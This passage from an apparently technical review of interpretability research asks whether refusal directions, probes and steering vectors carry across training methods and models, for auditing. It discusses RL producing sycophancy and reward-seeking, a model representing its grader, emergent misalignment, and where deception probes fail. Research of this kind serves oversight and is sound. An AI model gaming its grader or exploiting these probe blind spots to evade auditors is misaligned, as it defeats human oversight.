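which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user's hint ($s = 1$) and half don't ($s = 0$). If a training step makes the agreeing answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and agreement rises from 50% to 60%. It doesn't matter whether the grader cared about agreement or only about something that went along with it.

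Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint attached. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the training hints were right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The reward rule was the same in every run, so whether the model became sycophantic depended on how often the training hints were right.

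The second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, matters when researchers measure a trait inside the model. For visible traits, such as agreeing with the user, the term is zero because the same text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. But if the score is the activation along a fixed direction, training can change it by rotating the direction the model uses to represent the trait, even if the behaviour stays the same. An auditor can check for this by running identical text through both checkpoints, so that any difference in scores comes from the model's internals rather than from a change in what it writes. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of SAE features by training only the layers after the one they measured, so their results don't show how far directions rotate in practice.

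The other reason is the variety of training environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar framework, which predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a model goes through 10,000 training episodes. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every episode. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, each such trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, provided that the training is varied enough. Adding variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow shortcut, so that remedy could encourage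 reward-seeking.

Neither the o3 result nor the framework identifies a circuit. The o3 result is behavioural evidence, and the framework is a theory that van der Weij and colleagues checked against the rates of traits in RL runs. The closest thing to internal evidence is an Anthropic result that Højmark and colleagues cite. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that are easy to cheat in from those that aren't, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. So at least one model uses a representation of its grader, but it isn't known whether RL created that representation or repurposed one from pretraining.

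### How far a finding on the base model reaches

A positive finding about a base model is safer to reuse than a negative one. If researchers have found a circuit for a basic skill, they can expect most of it to remain after ordinary fine-tuning, probably with some heads added. The directions will often change little, so old probes and SAEs are much more likely to work than they would be on an unrelated model. They still need checking, as the failure on Gemma 2B shows. Duan's frozen probes also often lost accuracy after fine-tuning.

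Findings that a direction has no effect on behaviour, or that a model has no mechanism for a behaviour, are much riskier to carry over to a post-trained model, because post-training can connect an old direction to a new behaviour. An auditor who relies on either finding has to repeat the intervention on the post-trained model.

Most of the evidence for reuse also comes from fairly light SFT on models of at most 8 billion parameters. It may not extend to the long RL runs behind current frontier models, and there is already a reason to doubt that it does for dispositions. The two o3 checkpoints came from the same run and differed mainly in how much RL they had received. An audit of the early one would have found that the model's honesty depended only slightly on what it believed its grader wanted.

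## Does refusal have the same internal form however it was trained?

Researchers have studied the internals of refusal more than those of any other safety behaviour. Developers may train a model to refuse by showing it refusals to imitate, rewarding the answers people prefer, or teaching it to reason about a request before answering. If refusal took the same form inside every resulting model, an auditor would know what to look for in a new one. Early evidence suggested that it does, but later studies that varied the training have made this less certain.

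### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in each of the 13 chat models they tested. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. For safety training, the developers of Qwen and Yi had fine-tuned their models on example answers, while those of Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The internal form of refusal therefore didn't seem to depend much on the training objective.

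The method limits how much this shows, because subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one vector. The interventions showed that this vector was enough to switch refusal on or off, but other directions might do the same. Arditi and colleagues also drew requests from the same sources for every model, taking harmful ones from a few standard collections and harmless ones from Alpaca. Models may refuse other kinds of request in other ways.

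### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages. The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel, and the English direction affected refusal in all the others. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one.

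The languages differed more in how clearly the models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The separation was often weaker outside English, which weakens the refusal signal even if the direction is the same. Yoruba is the extreme case, with Llama-3.1-8B complying with 82.9% of harmful requests without any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English.

Like the comparison of English and Spanish verbs in Gemma, this experiment changes only the analysis distribution. It doesn't show whether refusal training entirely in Thai would produce the same direction as refusal training in English.

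### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, tasks the model can't do, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. It finds a separate direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

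A similarity of 0.5 sounds like partial agreement, but it could arise without any. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the same average over harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts differ from a common centre by three perpendicular vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, all of length one. The two refusal directions are then $a-c$ and $b-c$, and their cosine similarity is

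$$\frac{(a-c)\cdot(b-c)}{\|a-c\|\,\|b-c\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = 0.5,$$

although the two categories have nothing in common. The cosines therefore give little evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

SAE features provide better evidence. For each category, the researchers looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. A small set of features recurred across the categories, but many others appeared in only one or a few. Steering with a category's top ten features made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects. The category mainly affected the wording of the responses. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

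The core doesn't explain every refusal, at least as far as the safety direction captures it. With that direction ablated, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

### One is enough, but there are several

The claim that a single direction controls refusal is still contested, as *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, partly because researchers count directions in different ways. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones, which they defined by sets of perpendicular vectors whose non-negative combinations all control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.

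Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, instead counted how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. For harmful requests, one direction was enough in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Different ways of computing the direction often gave different vectors that worked about equally well. The two studies are compatible, because one direction can be enough even if several different ones would each work.

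The same team got a very different result when they told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions didn't reliably control these refusals. This may be partly because the team computed the directions at the end of finished answers, where they might reflect that the model had refused instead of its decision to refuse. But directions computed from harmful requests, which don't have that problem, also had little effect on these refusals. A model that follows an instruction to refuse doesn't have to judge the request harmful, so it makes sense that it would use a different mechanism.

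Wrongful refusals of harmless requests may be more complex too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that capturing 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more components for these refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. But this could be just because the harmless requests were more varied.

### Where in training the direction appears

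The evidence mostly suggests that the refusal direction comes from post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that the truthfulness direction is very similar in base and post-trained models, while the refusal direction differs. If the refusal direction came from pretraining instead, different kinds of refusal training might well use the same one.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The base model rarely refused, and the usual method found no direction in it that affected refusal. After SFT the method did find one, and the directions found after preference training and reinforcement learning were closely aligned with it. These stages differed in both data and objective, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which of the two mattered.

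Pretraining probably still contributes. *There Is More to Refusal* cites work by Kissane and colleagues showing that some base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. The base OLMo-2 model could also have relevant representations that this method can't find.

### The opening words of a refusal

The refusal direction appears during fine-tuning, so the example refusals in the fine-tuning data may affect its form. Labunets proposes that refusal occupies so few dimensions because these examples tend to begin in similar ways.

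Many refusals open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so their first token is "I". Let $h$ be the model's final activation just before it starts to answer, and $r$ the first token of the example refusal. The gradient of the loss $L$ on that token is

$$\nabla_h L = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the output vector of token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives it. Training pushes $h$ against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", it pushes the activations for all harmful requests in roughly the same direction. Different openings push them in different directions.

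To measure the result, Labunets built a matrix with one row per harmful request. Each row is the model's activation on that request minus the average activation on harmless requests. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square:

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

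Singular values of (10, 1, 1) give 102/100 = 1.02, so the signal lies almost entirely in one direction. Values of (5, 5, 5) give 75/25 = 3, so the signal is spread evenly over three directions.

The same measure applies to the opening tokens, where it equals one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", 1.25 if 80% do, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common.

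In the OLMo-2 chat model, the stable rank of the activations was only about 1 to 3, although each matrix had 60 rows. Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, in equal numbers. Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. In models trained on more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and the single direction accounted for less of the refusal.

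This is the most direct evidence that training data affects the geometry of refusal, because the runs differed only in the wording of the refusals. But it is narrow, since the model was small and already had a refusal direction from its original training. Labunets also seems to have assigned the refusals' openings without regard to the question, so the model could predict the right one only by memorising it. Some of the extra stable rank may therefore represent memorised first words rather than a richer refusal mechanism. Labunets also points out that stable rank measures how widely a signal spreads, not how strongly it affects behaviour.

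### Training with internal noise

Training can also change the geometry without more varied wording. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's hidden activations during training, so that the model has to behave well despite the disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied this to the fourth layer of Llama-2-7B's chat version. In a second copy, they disturbed only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

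They expected the noise to scatter the refusal signal. To check, they took the differences in activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and calculated how much of the variance each component explained.

| Version of the model | First component | Second component | Both together | Approximate stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 54% | 2.0 |
| Disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% | 2.3 |
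| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 20% | 74% | 1.9 |

The last column follows from the first component's share, because the stable rank is one divided by that share.

Abbas and colleagues describe the refusal signal in the latent adversarial model as more concentrated. The top two components together do account for more of the signal, but most of the increase came from the second. A plane therefore fits the signal much better than before, while a line fits it only slightly better. The stable rank hardly changed, which shows that a single number can fail to reflect this kind of change.

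The copy with disturbed embeddings also received further training but didn't show the same concentration, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. However, the result comes from one model family at one size, and its successors may respond differently.

### Plain answers, reasoning and preferences

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made a broader comparison. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each in three ways:

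- One version learned to imitate plain answers, including refusals.
- Another learned to imitate answers that followed written reasoning about whether the request was safe.
- A third learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called ORPO.

In each model family, the three versions had different refusal directions. Noise in the analysis doesn't seem to explain this, because recomputing a version's direction from other samples of the prompts usually gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original. In all three families, the plain and preference versions' directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning version's.

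Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method shapes refusal, not just the data. But the plain and reasoning versions had the same objective, imitating text, and differed in what that text contained. The preference version had a different objective and somewhat different examples, yet its refusal direction ended up closer to the plain version's. So the content of the example answers may matter more than the objective, which would fit Labunets's result.

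Timing could explain part of the difference. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so the computation that produces a refusal may happen later than in the other versions. A direction measured before the reasoning would then differ even if the same mechanism eventually produced the refusal. The reasoning version of Llama often refused direct requests without any visible reasoning and still differed from the other versions, which is some evidence against this explanation.

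Nguyen and colleagues also argue that reasoning produces a distinct type of refusal circuit, largely independent of architecture, but their detailed results support this less well. In the reasoning versions, the MLP layer with the largest effect promotes refusal in Llama but works against it in Gemma and Qwen. Qwen also relies mainly on MLPs whichever way it was trained. The team used a fixed random seed, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same method would differ.

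### Two kinds of refusal under one protocol

Comparisons between kinds of refusal have a similar problem. A model may learn to refuse harmful requests at one stage of training and to admit ignorance at another, from unrelated datasets, so any internal difference between the two could come from these differences in training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried to remove this confound by training three chat models on both kinds of refusal under one protocol, with knowledge first and safety second.

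The models were tested on 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. Each has its own control, a nearly identical request that the model should answer. Subtracting the control gives a refusal direction that depends little on topic or phrasing.

| Model family | Similarity of the two directions, original chat model | After the shared training |
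|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.70 |

These are cosine similarities at the layer where the two directions agree most. They are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal categories, because the two directions here aren't computed by subtracting the same average. If two directions have cosine similarity $c$, a share $(1+c)/2$ of each one's squared length lies along their common direction. That share is 85% to 90% for these models.

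A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals, with an accuracy of 80% to 86%. A probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with an accuracy of only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The knowledge probe may rely on signs that a name is unfamiliar, which don't help to identify a harmful request. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers specify why.

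The protocol removes only part of the training history. All three models could refuse before the experiment began, so the similarity after training may be left over from the original developers' training. Starting from base models, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would have been a cleaner test.

### A fact about models or about refusal data?

The finding that refusal is one direction may reflect patterns in refusal datasets more than a general property of language models. The example refusals in those datasets tend to start with the same few words, and researchers tend to analyse the results with the same few collections of harmful requests. One direction accounted for less of the refusal behaviour when Labunets varied the openings, and other researchers found more directions when they varied the reasons for refusing.

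Each kind of refusal is unlikely to have a wholly separate mechanism. The 11 categories of refusal had SAE features in common, and safety and knowledge refusals still had largely similar directions after Son and colleagues' extra training.

But the core could come from shared wording. Refusals on very different grounds often use the same stock phrases, so the core may be little more than preparation to write "I'm sorry". In the multilingual results, however, refusals in Thai and German begin with different tokens but have nearly parallel directions, so the direction must represent something more general than a particular first word. It could still be a general plan to apologise and decline, which the model learned from formulaic examples and expresses in whichever language it is using.

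One test would be to train a base model on refusals whose wording depends on the reason, so that refusals of harmful requests and admissions of ignorance have no stock phrases in common. If the shared features still formed, they would have to represent something about declining itself. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for a dominant refusal direction is strongest for models trained on formulaic refusals. Auditors should be slower to assume one in a model that learned to give varied or reasoned refusals.

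## Can a probe or direction found in one model be used in another?

Even when two chat models both have a refusal direction, an auditor can't copy the vector from one model into the other. Their activation vectors often have different numbers of entries, and nothing in separate training makes their axes match. The auditor can instead learn a conversion between the two activation spaces and apply it to the direction. If this worked reliably, researchers could build a safety tool once, with labelled data, and reuse it on models with different training. One study in 2026 found that it works almost perfectly for refusal, while another found that converted directions had little more effect than random ones.

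A probe may work on a closely related model without conversion. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that safety probes from base models work unchanged on distilled versions of those models, even though the safety direction has rotated.

### Fitting a map between two models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tried all 110 ordered pairs of a source model, which supplies the tool, and a target model, which receives it. Their method has four steps:

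1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, in a middle or later layer.
2. Fit a linear map $y \approx Wx + b$ from source activations $x$ to target activations $y$. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.
3. Build the tool in the source model from labelled examples and multiply it by $W$. The offset $b$ cancels, because a direction is a difference between two activations.
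4. Apply the result to the target, and compare its effect with those of the target's own tool and of control directions of the same size.

They report the comparison as recovery,

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the behaviour without any intervention. If a target refuses 2% of harmless prompts by default, 82% when researchers add its own refusal direction and 42% when they add the carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%.

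How well the refusal direction transferred depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. With 5,400 ordinary questions, the transferred direction recovered on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions raised recovery to 102%, while using only mathematics problems gave 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, even when they came from the source model and went through the same map.

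In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming, while adding a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. With the map fitted only on ordinary questions, the model named the jobs as usual, but with the fuller map it replied that it couldn't help.

Removing a transferred direction worked less well at first, recovering 82% of the effect of removing the target model's own direction, even with the fuller map. This rose to 101% when the researchers transferred a separate direction for each layer instead of removing one direction from all layers.

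With the fuller map, neither model family nor size made much difference. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B. Transfer was less even in other studies. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), refusal steering from the same small Llama model transferred well to larger Llama models but less well to Qwen, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers paired the layers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2 to change the language of a response, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

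### How much of the tool the map covers

Ridge regression can learn what to do with a direction only if the prompts used for fitting make the source's activations vary along it. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. Split the source's activation space into perpendicular directions, and let $s_i$ be how much the fitting activations vary along direction $i$. If $a_i$ is the tool's component along that direction, the map keeps only a share $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of it. The coverage score is the fraction of the tool's length that remains:

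$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

Suppose a tool of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along a direction where the prompts vary a lot, and a component of 0.6 along a direction where they don't vary at all. The map keeps nearly all of the first component and none of the second, so $c$ is about 0.8.

They then prove a bound on the resulting error. Assume that, on these prompts, the target's activations are a linear function $A$ of the source's, plus noise. On average over the noise, the angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies

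$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it is large if $A$ shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, the error can be up to about 28 degrees for the map fitted on ordinary questions, which has an average coverage of $c = 0.88$, and up to about 6 degrees for the fuller map, which has a coverage of 0.995.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Average coverage $c$ | Refusal steering recovered |
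|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 0.46 | 2% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% |
| Ordinary questions, plus harmful and harmless prompts from other collections | 0.96 | 88% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 0.97 | 102% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 256 of each | 0.995 | 102% |

The format of the text used to fit the map matters, as well as its topic. One direction picks out correct answers to ARC, a school science test, and is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. The map fitted on ordinary questions alone, including 600 from ARC, recovered only 16% of this direction's benefit. Adding unlabelled candidate answers raised recovery to 88%.

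Coverage is only part of the explanation. An error of 28 degrees would leave 88% of the carried direction's length along the target's own direction, which should preserve more than 54% of the effect. For many pairs, $\kappa$ is therefore probably well above 1. If $\kappa$ were 2, the map fitted on ordinary questions could be wrong by 72 degrees, while the fuller map could be wrong by only 12. With the ordinary questions, average recovery also ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. The coverage score can't predict this difference because it depends almost entirely on the source model.

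### What a recovery of 102% shows

Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models, but the maps that recovered about 100% had already been fitted to the target's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If a linear function of the source's activations separates the two groups of prompts, a least-squares map will closely predict the target's average activation for each group. The difference between these averages is the target's refusal direction. The map should therefore return roughly that direction from any source that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, regardless of how the source produces refusals.

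Mistral-7B, one of the source models, fits this explanation. It refuses only 9% of harmful prompts, and adding its own refusal direction makes it refuse only 20% of harmless ones. Yet it supplied directions to all ten target models, and the lowest recovery across the 500 runs with the fullest map was 67%. A model that rarely refuses can thus provide a direction that makes other models refuse. The models may share a representation of harm, as one would expect from broad pretraining, rather than a mechanism for refusing.

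The 54% from ordinary questions is lower but in some ways better evidence of a correspondence, because that map was fitted without harmful instructions. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also fitted their maps only on benign prompts. They studied models that can call external tools, using requests such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a direction associated with harmful tool calls in a smaller model and mapped it to a larger one in the same family, in one case from 8 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the interventions transferred successfully. However, their benign prompts also involved tool use, so the maps may have covered much of the relevant region.

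Oozeer and colleagues had already transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters in 2025, for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained its maps between models on each task's own data. The coverage account predicts that transfer will work in that case, but the same objection applies to this result as to the 102% figure.

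Transferring a refusal direction also saves the auditor little work. With the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, Armstrong and colleagues could build a direction directly in the target model that recovered 97% of the full effect, compared with 103% for the transferred one. The savings were larger for tools that detect a property. A sentiment probe transferred through a map fitted on data that included ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews.

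### Misalignment directions that did no better than random ones

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a much less encouraging result. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code. One effect was that the models inserted code into answers where it didn't belong, and Syed counted how many of 115 responses did this.

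In each model, the misalignment direction was the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it. Subtracting a model's own direction removed the unwanted code in 21 to 51 responses, depending on the model. Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions between models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, subtracting the mapped direction removed the code in 13 to 46 responses, depending on the pair. But in all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half the effect, so the mapped direction failed Syed's test of specificity.

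Syed concludes that directions carried over from another model affect behaviour without specifically targeting misalignment. In Llama, random vectors as long as the model's own misalignment direction changed at most two responses, while random vectors as long as the carried directions had a large effect. Both were applied at the same layer, so the carried directions were probably much longer. This length may have hidden an effect specific to misalignment, because a long enough vector in any direction may stop a small model from writing unwanted code.

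The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to fit the map | 5,400 ordinary questions, with or without prompts suited to the tool | The 115 evaluation prompts |
| Model size | 1 to 72 billion parameters | 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| Layer steered | Usually halfway through the model | The last |
| Outcome | Refusals of harmless prompts appear | Unwanted code disappears |
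| Origin of the behaviour | Already in the chat model | Added by fine-tuning |
| Effect of random directions | At most 1% of the native effect | At least half the effect of the carried direction |

Model size and family are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because three of Syed's four models were also in the larger study, where refusal steering transferred to them well. The data used to fit the map could matter more. Activations on 115 prompts can vary along at most 114 of a thousand or more directions, so the map may have lost much of the misalignment direction. Linear maps also fit less well in the last layer, where they explained 34% of the variance on new prompts in Armstrong and colleagues' tests, compared with 47% halfway through the network.

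The outcomes also differ in how hard they are to produce. Almost any disruption can stop a model from inserting code, but steering in a random direction is unlikely to produce a fluent refusal. The origin of the behaviour could matter too, since fine-tuning on the same data may change each model differently. Syed's result shows that a large change in behaviour isn't enough to establish that a misalignment direction has transferred. Whether such directions can transfer is still open, because nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

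### Choosing the comparison

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) transferred a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen through a dictionary of features learned for both models, and both became similarly sycophantic when it was applied. Syed points out that the experiment didn't compare the vector with random or perpendicular directions, so a general disruption of the models could explain the result.

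Matching the length of the control vectors is not always enough, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They compared other directions with one that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Random directions had 26.5% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it had 73%.

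In that case, a transferred direction could recover most of the native effect while being quite different from the native direction. High recovery is therefore weak evidence that two directions match. The figures come from one behaviour and one layer, and other cases differ. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the real vectors clearly affected the intended behaviour, while controls with the same length or the same side effects had almost no effect on it.

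Random directions are also a weak baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including those the model uses for other purposes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model, a vector meant to make the model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. But three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, by contrast, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.085.

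A control can also be too similar to the direction under test. If such a control has a larger effect, that is poor evidence that the direction is non-specific. Luo and colleagues built their steering vector by averaging the differences between paired examples. For one set of controls, they randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging. Of the 320 resulting vectors, a quarter still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8.

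*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes comparing a vector with one built by the same recipe for a competing target. For a refusal direction carried from one model to another, the equivalent control might be a direction that separates legal from medical questions, carried through the same map. Armstrong and colleagues' controls all start from random vectors, so they don't show whether other meaningful directions would also have made the target models refuse.

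### Probes and steering vectors need different conversions

Steering vectors and probes need different conversions between models, because a steering vector is added to an activation, while a probe computes a score from one. Suppose two models store the same two numbers, but the second model stores the first number at ten times the scale. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ in the first model becomes $(10, 1)$ in the second. A probe that adds the two numbers has weights $(1, 1)$ in the first model, but needs weights $(0.1, 1)$ in the second to give the same score. In general, the map from source to target converts a steering vector, and the transpose of a map fitted from target to source converts a probe.

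In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both rules on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, with maps fitted only on neutral text. They measured how well probes detect truthfulness and sentiment by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

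Probes did better than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC overstates their performance because it changes little near its maximum. On a measure without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their original performance and did better than steering vectors in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than they fitted neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

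A transferable probe can look useless if researchers map it into the new model with the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped four probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of the advantage over guessing that Gemma's own probes had, and one did slightly worse than guessing. With the rule for probes, all four kept at least 86%.

### A deception probe across three families

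Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, avoided fitting a map by describing each activation in terms that don't depend on a model's axes. Nyoma ran 48 neutral anchor prompts through every model. If $a_1, \dots, a_{48}$ are a model's activations on these prompts, an activation $h$ becomes the list

$$\big(\cos(h,a_1),\ \cos(h,a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(h,a_{48})\big).$$

This list has 48 entries regardless of the model's width, and rotating the model's whole activation space doesn't change any of them. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore run directly on another's.

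Nyoma collected honest answers and lies about 24 facts from three small models of different families: Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. To get the lies, Nyoma told the models to play a role in a story where a false statement was true. Probes trained on one model detected lies in the others with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was still 0.821 when the other models were lying in a bluffing game instead of a story.

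Prompt length may explain part of the result, because the prompts that asked for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer failed for pairs involving Phi-3. The Qwen probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero, so it scored nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Padding also disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether prompt length caused the original success in those pairs. The results are reasonable evidence that probes transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 families for lies that a prompt asked for.

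Nyoma also tried steering Qwen with the deception direction. Adding it never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored a truthful one. The probe may detect a difference between the two kinds of response without identifying what makes the model lie.

### When the target may not have the mechanism

Armstrong and colleagues measured recovery only in target models where the model's own direction worked. They excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal steering because it refuses so few harmful prompts without steering. They also excluded two small models as targets for the ARC direction because those models' own directions did little or nothing to improve their accuracy. They used each target's own refusal direction to decide how strongly to steer it. In Qwen2.5-72B, they steered three quarters of the way through the network because the model's own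 direction had no effect at the halfway point.

These choices are sensible because recovery means little when the native effect is close to zero. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal in which carried vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time and native ones 68.0%, against a baseline of 65.7%. The recovery formula would give 230%, although the difference between carried and native vectors wasn't statistically significant.

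But because of the exclusions, the 102% applies only to models already known to have a working refusal direction. An auditor can't assume a new model has one, particularly if it learned to refuse in an unusual way. A high coverage score isn't evidence of one, because the score would be almost the same for a target without it. Bonás and colleagues' method has a related limitation, because they chose the layer in each larger model using a probe trained on that model's own labelled responses.

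An auditor can at least test a steering vector by applying it to the new model. If it makes the model refuse harmless prompts and well-chosen comparison directions don't, the model must have some mechanism that responds to it, though that may not be the mechanism that normally produces refusals. If the vector has no effect, the mechanism may be missing, the map between the two models may be poor, or the layer or strength may be wrong.

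When a probe is carried from one model to another, its failure can be hard to notice. Ridge regression always produces a map between the two models' activations, so the probe scores every activation whether or not the new model represents the property. If a carried deception probe gives low scores to all of the new model's answers, the model may be honest or the probe may not work there. To find out which, the auditor needs examples in which the new model is known to be lying, and with enough of those the auditor could train a probe on the new model directly.

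## Do detectors of deception and hidden goals work on models trained differently?

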